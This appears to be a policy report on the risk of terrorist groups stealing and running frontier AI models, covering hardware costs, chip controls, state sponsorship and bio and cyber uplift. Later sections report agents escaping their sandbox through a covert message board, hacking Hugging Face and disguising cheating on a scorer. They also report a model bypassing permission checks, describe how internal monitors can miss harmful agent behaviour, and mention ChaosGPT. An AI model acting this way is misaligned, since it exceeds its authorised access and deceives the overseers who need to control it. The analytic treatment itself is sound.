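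Manufacturers mostly sell these chips in servers of eight, so a group would need two servers. Prices vary widely, but a server with eight H200s, a later chip with more memory, costs roughly $350,000, so two would cost about $700,000. Each draws about ten kilowatts at full load, and together they would use as much electricity as about 50 average European homes, not counting cooling. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost $35,000 a year. Aum Shinrikyo could have afforded this many times over, but an ordinary cell could not. An attacker with RAND's OC3 budget of $1 million would have only $300,000 left for the theft after buying the servers.

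Running a model costs less if its weights take up less space. Kimi K2.6, a later model in the same family, stores most of its weights at about half a byte each. *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, from the Bulgarian supercomputing centre Discoverer, describes running it on a single server with eight H200s. Other models can be compressed in the same way, usually with some loss of quality.

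Newer models raise the cost again. AMD, a competitor of Nvidia, puts the weights of Kimi K3 at about 1.56 terabytes. It ran the model on eight of its own MI355X chips, which each have about twice the memory of an H200, but it was not aiming for top speed. The H200 set-up in NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* needs 32 chips, or four servers. Developers of closed models generally don't publish the models' sizes, and the best may be larger still. Memory also makes up nearly two-thirds of the component costs of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

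### How many agents a group could run

Once the weights are in memory, the same chips can work on several tasks at once, so a group doesn't need a new server for every agent. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.6* gives measurements for long agent tasks. The model handled 48 tasks at once on 32 H200s, writing about 56 tokens (word fragments) per second for each task, and 64 tasks on 16 of the newer B200s. That is 1.5 agents per H200 or four per B200, so a server with eight H200s could run about 12.

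Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on its most-used internal platform alone. The table scales up the H200 measurements using the same rough figures for price and power.

| | One server | Two servers | Anthropic's number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 chips | 8 | 16 | 20,000 |
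| Agents at once | 12 | 24 | 30,000 |
| Cost of hardware | $350,000 | $700,000 | $875 million |
| Power before cooling | 10 kilowatts | 20 kilowatts | 25 megawatts |

The last column is only a rough guide to what Anthropic uses. Its models may be larger than Kimi K2.6, and many of its agents may spend much of their time waiting for a program to finish. A group could also run more than 12 agents on one server if it let them run more slowly. But these adjustments are small compared with a gap of 2,500 to one.

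A dozen agents could still do a lot of work. They don't sleep, so in a week they put in as many hours as 50 full-time workers. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which nine agents worked in parallel on an open problem in AI safety. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. After a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of computing, they had closed 97% of the gap between a weak result and the best one possible, compared with the 23% that two human researchers closed in a week.

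That result comes from Anthropic, which picked a problem where a computer could score each attempt. Most of what a violent group wants to know has no such score, and the group may not notice a wrong answer until somebody acts on it. The group would also have to check the work of its 12 agents, which could take up much of a small cell's time.

### Why a better successor is much harder

A group that could run a stolen model would still be far from able to train a better one. Suppose a developer uses 50,000 chips for 60 days on the first stage of training, which is within the range that Bengio and colleagues give. Sixteen chips of the same kind would take more than 500 years to do the same work. They also wouldn't have enough memory to start. Training needs several times as much memory as running the model, because the computer has to store information about how to adjust each weight as well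 as the weight itself.

The 500 years also leave out research. Developers run many smaller experiments before they commit to a big run, and some fail. A stolen model could supply some of the expertise this research requires. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which an AI model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and 15 months later they had nearly reached the test's ceiling. But terrorists would still need chips to run the experiments.

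Adjusting a finished model takes far less computing, so a group with a few servers could train a stolen model further on a subject it cared about, but it could not keep up with the frontier that way. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models trailed the best closed ones by four months. If a group stole a model one month after its release and needed three more months to get it running, it would have no lead left over open models. It would have spent $700,000 to run a model about as good as one it could have downloaded for free and run on much the same servers.

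### Skill and upkeep

Setting up a large open-weight model is routine for an engineer who has done it before. Discoverer's guide covers installing the software, dividing the model among the chips, tuning it and dealing with known problems. A competent programmer who had never done this could probably learn in weeks with a chatbot's help.

A stolen closed model would be harder to run because nobody publishes instructions for it. Chip makers write guides to open-weight models to attract customers. AMD wrote its Kimi K3 guide for people who wanted to use the model as soon as it came out. NVIDIA has no ready-made set-up for running Kimi K3 on some of its own chips, even though anyone can read how the model works. A developer writes its own software for running its closed models, so a thief who took only the weights would have to reconstruct part of that software. A group with an inside source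 could ask that person for the software too.

Once the system worked, breakdowns would be fairly rare. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate, 16 chips would suffer one about every four months. When a chip fails, a legitimate owner calls the manufacturer, but a group in hiding would have to find a spare itself. A movement that held territory would have more room and more people, but it would also face power cuts, dust and airstrikes. Either kind of group might depend on one or two engineers, as the Islamic State's workshops depended on their bomb makers.

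### Buying or renting

A group could rent chips from a cloud provider instead of buying them. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, 16 chips would cost about $35,000 a month, so renting would be cheaper than buying for the first 20 months. Renting would also be much quicker, since the machines are already running. But Epoch AI found that demand for AI output seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, which may make chips harder to rent at short notice.

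A cloud provider would have the group's payment details and could switch the machines off in minutes. Nobody could do that remotely to a server the group kept itself, but the group would still need someone to sell it, ship it and supply the electricity. A cell in a European city could have a server delivered but might have nowhere to run it unnoticed. A movement that governed a province would have room for a warehouse full of servers but would have trouble getting them shipped there.

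#### Checks on cloud customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

The reporting requirement would not cover a terrorist group running a stolen model, because somebody else would have trained it. The identity checks would be more useful, since a known extremist could not rent chips under his own name. But they would not cover American customers or providers in other countries, and a company with a respectable director could pass them. Checks also cost small providers money, intrude on ordinary customers' privacy and may drive some customers to competitors abroad.

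They would probably work best after a theft. A provider that knew which model had been stolen could look again at new customers who had just rented enough memory to run it. The list would still be long, because many start-ups and universities rent 16 chips at a time.

#### Tracking the chips

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes much broader controls, under which governments would treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium and know where every one of them is. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

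Under their plan, a seller would apply for a licence that identified the chips, the recipient and any intended transfer. Buyers with a good record could be exempt if they reported every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres to compare the chips with the declared inventory, and tamper-evident cameras would monitor the chips between visits. Owners would have to prove that they had destroyed old chips, so that nobody could secretly resell them.

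The chips would also help to enforce the rules. Hendrycks and colleagues propose changes to firmware, the basic software built into a chip, so that it could:

- estimate its location from the time that signals take to reach it, and switch itself off in a forbidden country
- stop working unless it regularly received a coded authorisation
- connect only to other chips on an approved list
- refuse to switch between training and inference without permission

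They say these features would reduce the number of working smuggled chips, but would not provide perfect security and could not replace export controls.

The comparison with uranium works better for states than for small groups. A bomb needs a minimum amount of material that few people can get, while a group needs only 16 of the millions of AI chips Nvidia has sold. Hendrycks and colleagues say that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres, but that can't be true of two servers in a back room. The location check is accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, so it could expose a chip that had moved from Singapore to Yemen, but not one that had moved to another building in the same city.

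Their argument about why chips matter also has a gap. They cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing that goes into a model and its scores on standard tests, and conclude that restricting chips substantially limits what terrorists can do. That is a good argument about people who want to train a model, but someone who steals one needs only enough chips to run it.

Nvidia objected to remote off switches in August 2025, arguing that hackers could exploit them. The company has a commercial interest in opposing them, since foreign customers may not want chips that Washington could disable, but the danger is real. Anyone who took over the system that authorises chips could shut down a large part of the world's AI at once, which might well appeal to anti-technology extremists.

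Chip controls would therefore do little to stop a group from running a dozen agents, but they could do much more to stop it from running thousands or training a successor, because the group would have to get tens of thousands of chips past them.

### Would a state help?

A friendly government could supply most of what a group lacked, including chips, electricity, engineers and a place that foreign police can't enter. Political scientists have asked whether a government would take a comparable risk with nuclear weapons.

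Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, argue that a state would not give terrorists a nuclear weapon. A leader who did not fear retaliation could launch the weapon himself, so giving it to terrorists makes sense only if he expects to remain anonymous. They think he would be found out. Investigators worked out which group was responsible in 97% of the attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or a major ally. Tracing the group's sponsor would then be easy, because few countries sponsor terrorism and few groups have several sponsors. When they wrote, Pakistan was the only sponsor with nuclear weapons or enough material to make them.

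Their International Security policy brief, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, argues that a leader would trust only a professional group that his government had worked with for years. Pakistan, for example, would not stake its future on Hezbollah, which Iran sponsors. But a sponsor's long relationship with a group would lead investigators back to the sponsor. The brief adds that investigators mostly solve terrorist attacks with intercepted calls, informers, routine detective work and tips from allies, so the case against a sponsor would not depend on a chemical analysis of the bomb.

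The statistics support only part of this reasoning. The 97% refers to the group that carried out an attack, not its sponsor, and none of the attacks was nuclear. The rate for high-casualty attacks worldwide was 73%. Lieber and Press reply that proof of sponsorship may not matter much. The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism* recounts their example of a Hezbollah nuclear attack on Israel. Lieber and Press doubt that Israel's leaders would spare Tehran just because it was not completely certain who had supplied the bomb.

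The argument also applies only to deliberate transfers. Levi's *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism* distinguishes these from security breaches, in which terrorists get the weapon because a state guarded it badly. The threat of retaliation may persuade a government to improve its security, but it does not deter a thief or a corrupt guard.

#### Does the argument work for files?

The threat of retaliation would do much less to deter a state from giving a group an AI model than from giving it a nuclear weapon. A nuclear explosion would make the sponsor a target for destruction, whereas a group with a model might use it for translation, or fail to use it at all. States have often given groups dangerous equipment and survived. Cook and colleagues note that Iran gave armed drones directly to three militias in Iraq in 2022, and that the United Nations reported at least seven similar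 cases in 2023. A government would probably see a model as similar to a drone, at least until somebody used a model to kill thousands of people.

The files would also be harder to trace than nuclear material, which carries signs of the reactor or mine it came from. Copies of a file are identical unless the developer has marked each one. A government that handed over a model it had trained itself would be one of very few suspects, but if it had stolen the model from an American company, the suspects would include every insider, criminal gang and intelligence agency that might have taken the files. An open-weight model would give investigators no clue to who supplied it, but a group could download one without a sponsor.

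The methods that Lieber and Press emphasise would still work. Somebody has to deliver the files, explain how to use them and supply the servers, and those people make calls and have colleagues who talk. The attack would also leave the usual evidence, whatever software the attackers used to plan it. Investigators would probably identify the attackers almost as often as they do now. They would be less likely to prove where the AI came from, especially after a small attack, because governments put less effort into investigating those.

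A government has other reasons not to share the files. Once it gave a group a copy, it could not stop the group from passing copies to the group's allies or selling them to the government's enemies. The group might also turn against its sponsor. A sponsor can avoid these risks by running the model itself and giving the group only the results, or an account that the sponsor can close. The group would then not need to find chips and engineers. Cook and colleagues suggest that states could use AI to find targets quickly and guide violent groups to them.

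So Lieber and Press's conclusion holds best for a model that could plainly help to cause mass deaths and that only a few governments could have supplied, which might well describe an early AGI. It does not apply to AI models in general. A sponsor has little to fear from sharing a lesser model, but also little reason to give away the weights. The most likely form of help is an account on the sponsor's own servers, which would leave the group about as dependent on its sponsor as a ChatGPT user is on OpenAI.

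Model files are more likely than bombs to slip out of a government's control. If an intelligence agency steals a frontier model, its staff and contractors can copy it, and one of them may sell it. A terrorist group could then get the weights without any government deciding to help it.

### How long a group would have

The developer is the most likely to notice a theft, because it can see terabytes leaving its network or an employee opening files he doesn't need. But it may not notice quickly. Linwei Ding copied Google's files for 19 months, although those were documents, which are much smaller than weights and so easier to miss. A cloud provider, a chip dealer or a criminal who had been offered the files could also reveal the theft.

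If nobody noticed for 19 months, the group would have plenty of time to use the model, but it would be very outdated by the end. With open models four months behind, free downloads would have overtaken it more than a year earlier. The captured model would be most useful in the early months, when the group would still be busy finding machines and getting it to work.

Someone who commanded the developer's running systems could start immediately but would work under close supervision. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that an automated monitor checks every action by Anthropic's agents on its internal platform before the action takes effect. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the decisions that Anthropic analysed in August. A second system reviews what the agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people look at about 50 of them. These systems are good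 at catching an agent that does something strange. They might be worse at catching an employee whose harmful project looked like ordinary research, or one with permission to change the monitor.

#### The stolen-weights scenario

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined how well the American government could handle the theft of a very capable model. In its scenario, a leading American developer has a model that shows strong signs of general intelligence. The developer plans to pause for at least a few months because its safeguards aren't ready. During the pause, a foreign power steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and uses the model to build more powerful ones. The foreign power may lose control of these new models, or keep control and use them to attack other countries.

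Wasil and colleagues found that the government would have few options after the theft because nobody can "unrelease" the weights. The government might need an agreement among everyone who had a copy. They therefore focused mostly on prevention. Intelligence agencies would look for signs of a planned theft, and the government could lock down the data centre, put diplomatic pressure on the suspect or disrupt its hackers in advance. The most dangerous research might have to move to a secure national laboratory. Wasil and colleagues also recommended a hotline, a dedicated emergency unit, written plans, regular drills, and auditors stationed inside the companies.

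Some of this had changed by late 2026. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic has committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company. They resemble the auditors that Wasil and colleagues wanted, but the commitment is voluntary and mainly concerns the pace of development. The export directive to Anthropic in June showed that officials can get a closed model withdrawn quickly, though that would not have affected a stolen copy. Wasil and colleagues assumed that the companies' security could not stop states or well-resourced non-state groups. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly at or just below SL3, so that assumption still looks right for states but may be slightly too pessimistic for terrorists.

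#### What a government could do about terrorists

Terrorists would be easier to stop than the foreign power in the scenario, which had its own data centres and could not be arrested. A government could give cloud companies a description of the stolen model, ask server dealers for the names of recent buyers, freeze the group's money and raid any building where it found the machines. If the group controlled the territory it was in, armed forces could bomb the building or cut its electricity. Meanwhile, the developer could test its own copy of the model to find out what the thieves could do with theirs, and use it to fix the software flaws they were most likely to find.

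Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a company could deter thieves by announcing that it had planted backdoors in its weights, so that anyone who ran a stolen copy might be exposed. The announcement could be a bluff, because a group with two servers and a borrowed engineer would struggle to check it. But the company's customers would hear it too, and many would not want to depend on a model with a backdoor.

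All of this works only while the group keeps the files to itself. A group about to lose its servers could publish the weights out of spite, or threaten to publish them unless the government called off the search. Hendrycks and colleagues think that publicly releasing a model that can help build weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than a rival superpower stealing it. A government that found the servers would therefore have to judge, perhaps in only a few hours, whether a raid would recover the weights or cause their release.

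## What control of the system would let a group do

People who warn about terrorists with AI may mean that attacks will become somewhat deadlier, that small groups will be able to kill on a scale they never could before, or that whoever captures the right system will rule everyone else. These claims need different evidence, and the outcomes they describe require different levels of control. An ordinary account can help with a shooting, but lasting power over others would probably require control of something like an AGI.

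### Deadlier conventional attacks

In September 2026 Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argued in Breaking Defense article *Overlooking the obvious* that terrorists are most likely to benefit from AI by carrying out better attacks with guns and explosives. He pointed out that such attacks already kill thousands of people a year, and that many fail because the attackers are incompetent or badly organised.

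Brobst compares the Boston Marathon bombing, which killed five people, with the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168. He also compares the San Bernardino shooting, which killed 14, with the Paris attacks of November 2015, which killed 130. He attributes most of the difference in deaths within each pair to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI can help with.

The comparison overstates the role of information. A married couple carried out the San Bernardino attack, while the Paris attackers were a much larger team backed by the Islamic State, and several of them had fought in Syria. A chatbot couldn't have given the couple accomplices or combat experience. But Brobst's general point fits the accounts of former Boko Haram members, who mostly described help with weapons and tactics the group already used.

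Brobst wants AI companies to treat conventional threats about as seriously as weapons of mass destruction. He proposes that they hire specialists in conventional weapons, work with the police to find suspicious accounts, and restrict help with translating weapons manuals. Free software can already do much of that translation, but Brobst argues that people are more likely to use information when it is easier to get.

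Whether he is right about priorities depends on numbers that nobody has. If terrorists killed 7,500 people a year and AI made their attacks 10% deadlier, 750 more people would die each year. If AI also created a one-in-2,000 chance each year of an attack that killed two million people, that would add an average of 1,000 deaths a year. AI could therefore be most likely to help terrorists with conventional attacks, even if the companies are right to worry more about the rarer danger.

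A group planning a conventional attack has little reason to capture a frontier model, because it can get much of the same help from a commercial account or a free downloadable model.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its biological weapons failed. The claim that AI would put mass killing within reach of more groups therefore depends largely on whether AI could make up for missing laboratory skill.

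The best evidence comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, spent up to eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. Their tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, which came close to giving the second group models without safeguards.

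Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The difference is too small to show that AI helped or hindered them, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

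There were signs of a modest benefit. The group with AI had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and learned to grow cells about six days sooner. An analysis that pooled all the tasks, which the researchers added after seeing the results, estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI may instead have made success less likely.

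The models often recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not know enough to notice. People with and without access to AI both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, those with access became somewhat less confident in AI, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

Terrorists would face obstacles that the trial left out. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants didn't have to combine the tasks into one project or hide from the police. But a terrorist group could take longer than the trial's eight weeks and recruit trained people. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues say it shouldn't be used to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board but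 no authority over the design.

#### What developers say about newer models

Developers describe their 2026 models in more worrying terms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons of these kinds. Anthropic judges that its newest model has reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though it acknowledges "some uncertainty" about this.

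Anthropic was already less sure about CB-2 in June, when it said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) similarly treats all three models in that family as High capability in biology and chemistry, a category that roughly corresponds to CB-1.

These judgements are compatible with the trial, because models improved in the year after it and a cautious developer will treat a model as dangerous before there is proof. Anthropic also relies heavily on automated tests and the opinions of a few experts. Hong and colleagues found that high scores on biology tests may exaggerate how much a model helps a novice in the lab. Nobody appears to have published a similar trial with 2026 models, so it is unclear how much of the gap between test scores and practical help remains.

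Control of the system would make more difference to a biological attack than to a conventional one. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has extra safeguards that block dangerous work in biology. Anyone can use Fable, while Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos only to people and organisations it has vetted. Someone who stole the weights would have the model without those extra safeguards.

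The evidence doesn't show that stealing a model would let a cell of amateurs cause mass casualties. A group like Aum, with its own scientists and laboratory, would be a more serious concern because it could check the model's advice and act on it, though such a group would be dangerous even without AI.

### Cyberattacks on infrastructure

Both developers also rate their recent models as strong at hacking. OpenAI treats the GPT-5.6 models as High capability in cybersecurity, and Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the strongest cyber capabilities of any models it has released.

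Such models can break into real systems, not only simulated ones. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. No human directed either break-in. A terrorist group with a similar model might not need its own hacker.

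But the group would have far fewer copies, because two servers could run only about two dozen. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents took part in the wider activity and 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the agents behind most of the attack used an enormous amount of reasoning, which takes computing power. It also predicts that many other models, including open ones, will soon be about as capable.

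A group that breaks into a company is also still several steps from killing anyone. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) separates the use of an AI system from the initial harm and the eventual impact. In its example of cyberterrorism, a non-state group uses AI to attack critical infrastructure, the attack takes a service offline, and people then die or lose money. Better detection of intruders and the threat of prosecution can discourage the attempt, AI-assisted defence can make it fail, and spare equipment and plans for rapid repair can limit the damage if it succeeds. The paper offers this as an illustration and makes no claim about how likely such an attack is.

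Recovery can matter as much as defence. In December 2015, after months of preparation, hackers whom the US government later linked to Russian military intelligence cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers restored it within hours, partly by going to substations and operating the equipment by hand.

AI could plausibly enable a terrorist group to carry out an attack of that size. The evidence that a cyberattack could kill thousands is much weaker. Such an attack would have to disable something essential for days or weeks, while hospitals' generators, manual controls and repair crews failed to make up for the loss.

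### Lasting power over others

Control of an early AGI might put a group in power, which an attack alone would not do, however deadly. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the whole world. An early AGI could provide such a lead, the argument goes, because it could do AI research. Its holder would set copies of it to work on a better version, which would be better at research and so produce the next version sooner. A lead of a few months would keep growing until the holder had hacking tools, weapons and powers of persuasion that nobody could match, and could stop anyone else from building a rival system. If a small group captured the system early enough, its size wouldn't matter, because the system would do the work that otherwise requires a large staff.

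The developer would still have its model after a group stole a copy. On the day of the theft, the group would at best be level with the developer. The group would have far fewer copies, and the developer might already be testing a successor. Governments could also use the developer's models, and they have armies and police forces. Even a monopoly on advanced AI might not let a group rule the world. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not come to rule the world, though it never seriously tried.

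#### How fast the system improves itself

Suppose the capability of the best AI systems doubles every T months. Someone with a lead of m months then has a system that is better by this factor:

advantage = 2^(m/T)

A four-month lead makes a system about 1.3 times as capable as its nearest rival if capability doubles every year, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month. "Capability" is loosely defined, but this difference explains why people who expect rapid self-improvement worry so much about who gets AGI first.

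Rapid AI improvement would probably help the developer more than a thief, because the developer has far more chips for research. The thief would fall behind sooner if capability doubled every month than if it doubled every year. He would benefit only if an AGI could find large improvements using very little computing. Someone who controlled the developer's running systems would be more dangerous, because he would be using the developer's chips for his research until somebody stopped him.

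Models don't yet seem close to improving themselves without people. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 remains well below the level of the company's human researchers and engineers, and it said essentially the same about Claude Opus 5. None of the GPT-5.6 models reached OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement.

#### Whether attack or defence is easier

If attacking is much easier than defending, a group with a slightly older model and few copies could still do great damage. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that the balance between attack and defense can change as both sides invest more. Their argument applies well to software. An attacker can usually find a flaw that the defender missed when both sides have little ability to search for them, but has little left to exploit once the defender can find nearly all of them.

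Biological attacks are harder to counter than cyberattacks, because developers can patch a software flaw the same day, while a vaccine takes time to develop, make and distribute.

If attacking were easier than defending, that would also be a problem for a group that wanted to rule, because its enemies could just as easily attack its leaders, buildings and computers. The advantage would therefore help people who want to destroy things much more than people who want to govern.

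#### How many comparable systems exist

How much a group would gain from capturing a system also depends on how many similar systems exist. In October 2023 the UK Government published five scenarios for AI in 2030. In one, a large company launches a service that it calls AGI. Most people can afford to use it, and other laboratories are close behind. Officials in the scenario worry about what would happen if bad actors got hold of the system, but a group that captured it would soon face several others as good as its own.

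The same document describes a more dangerous possibility, in which one company gets so far ahead that its model controls several key systems, directly or through other models built on it. An intruder who controlled that model could gain power over a whole country, even if the model never improved itself.

So far, older capabilities have spread quickly. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing than GPT-3 required. This spread makes it harder to keep a capability away from terrorists, but it also makes it harder for them to dominate others, who are likely to have the same capability.

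A terrorist group that stole a copy of today's best model could therefore not realistically use it to rule the world. Local control is a more realistic danger. A movement that already governed a province could use AI to read residents' messages and identify dissidents, and a few AI agents on one server might be enough to do this for a town. An open-weight model would probably be good enough, so the movement wouldn't need to steal one.

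### When defence loses

The reply that governments would have better AI holds only if better AI can stop an attack. Bostrom questioned that kind of assumption in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white or grey, which stand for good or mixed technologies. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes mostly to luck.

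Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large factories. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists had discovered an easy way for anyone to release the same energy at home. Governments could have banned it, but some people would have done it anyway.

His hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly suffer devastation unless it leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals from doing things nearly everyone condemns, the world can't reliably solve problems that require global cooperation, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a halving of world output that lasts more than a decade.

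The danger depends on how many people could use the technology:

expected number of attackers = people able to do it × fraction willing to do it

If one person in ten million is willing to carry out an attack and 10,000 people are able to, the chance that even one of them would try is about one in 1,000. If a billion people are able to, about 100 would try. The authorities would have to stop all of them, and a newer model than the attackers' would help only if it could find the attackers or block the attack.

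A captured AI could make mass destruction easier by finding a simple method, or by supplying the skill that a known method requires. The group could then cause destruction, but would not gain control. It might try to turn this ability into power by threatening everyone else, but if the method were easy, other groups could soon make the same threat.

Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident that his hypothesis is false. No known technology fits it, and the novices' results in Massachusetts suggest that laboratory biology, at least, was not yet easy in 2025. The remedies he considers include surveillance thorough enough to catch nearly anyone preparing an attack. Whoever controlled such surveillance would have nearly the same lasting power that people fear terrorists could get from AGI.

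Bernardi and colleagues favour a less drastic approach, in which society accepts that a capability will spread and reduces the harm it does. As Britain adapted to cars, for example, pedestrian deaths eventually fell, partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns. This kind of adaptation can happen in advance, but much of it comes from experience. It therefore suits blackouts and bombings better than an attack so destructive that nobody would get a second chance to prepare.

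### Would a captured system obey?

Even if a group captured an AI system, the system might not follow orders. It could refuse a task, or accept it and then do something that nobody wanted.

Refusals would be the easier problem for the group, because anyone who holds the weights can train the model not to refuse. The group may not need to do this, since Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 cooperated with misuse, and believed users' unverifiable claims of authorisation, somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. The Hugging Face incident is a much better guide to the harder problem of knowing what the agents are doing, because their owner had some of the world's best AI engineers and still didn't know.

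#### How OpenAI lost control of its agents

OpenAI was training and testing new models in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Many of the agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. On 12 May 2026, one of them left a note for others in an internal service for storing software. Other agents then began using the service as a message board. Within two weeks, an agent had found a way to reach the internet.

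The company missed several chances to stop this. Axios reports that an internal team saw an agent using the message board in late May, and that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call let the test continue. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the service and shut it down. Security staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests without understanding what the board had been for. By 8 July the agents had created a new one.

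The test behind the attack, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident. Greenblatt's investigation, by METR and the non-profit Redwood Research, found that the agents worked out how to cheat on any task within about four hours. They then spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate, because they had read that the scorer checked how an agent got its answer. The agents' most common reason for joining the attack on Hugging Face was to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how agents got their answers, so these efforts gained them nothing.

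At one point an agent acknowledged in its written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised. In another case an agent held back until a second agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and Greenblatt found that agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

OpenAI's security staff noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, began stopping the tests and connected the agents to the Hugging Face attack the next day. Nearly ten weeks had passed since the first message. OpenAI now calls the incident a "warning shot". It found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round obstacles in unintended ways, which probably made the behaviour more common.

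Greenblatt's team almost exclusively studied the period from 7 to 13 July and did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, so much of the longer timeline rests on the company's own account. The agents were also taking a hacking test under reduced safeguards, which is unlike normal use. The incident shows that agents given a very hard task can pursue it by means their owner would have forbidden, and can do so for weeks without the owner understanding what is happening. It does not show that AI systems want to escape or take over.

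#### What that would mean for a violent group

Such behaviour would harm a group in hiding more than it harmed OpenAI. Agents that broke into other companies' computers to finish a task could lead investigators straight to the group. If agents faked a result, the group could end up with a plan that didn't work, and few groups would have anyone able to tell. A terrorist who removed a model's training against harmful acts might also remove some of what stopped it from giving him false results.

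However, most tasks wouldn't go this wrong. Anthropic's monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 bypassing safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it examined, always to finish the user's task. A group that wanted translations or code would usually get them. The risk would be greatest with long, ambitious projects that nobody could supervise closely, which are the projects that would make an AGI worth capturing.

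### Setting a system loose

Some people might not care whether the system obeyed them. A few violent actors want everyone dead, and one of them could release a system to do as much harm as possible. The UK Government said in its October 2023 discussion paper on frontier AI that a bad actor could give a system a goal, such as preserving itself, that led it to reduce human control. It suggested that terrorists might do this to harm society or get attention, and that others might do it because they believe advanced AI is humanity's natural successor.

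According to the paper, an AI system could reduce human control only if it were disposed to do so and able to succeed against people who tried to stop it. Much of the debate about whether AI might turn against humanity is about disposition, because nobody knows whether a system would develop such goals by accident. If someone released a system deliberately, they would choose its goal, which would largely remove that uncertainty. The main question would then be whether the system could succeed.

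In April 2023 an anonymous user set up ChaosGPT, a crude agent that ran on OpenAI's models, and told it to destroy humanity. It looked up powerful weapons, posted threats on Twitter and achieved nothing. Its creator may have meant it as a joke, but the episode suggests that some people would give an AI such a goal.

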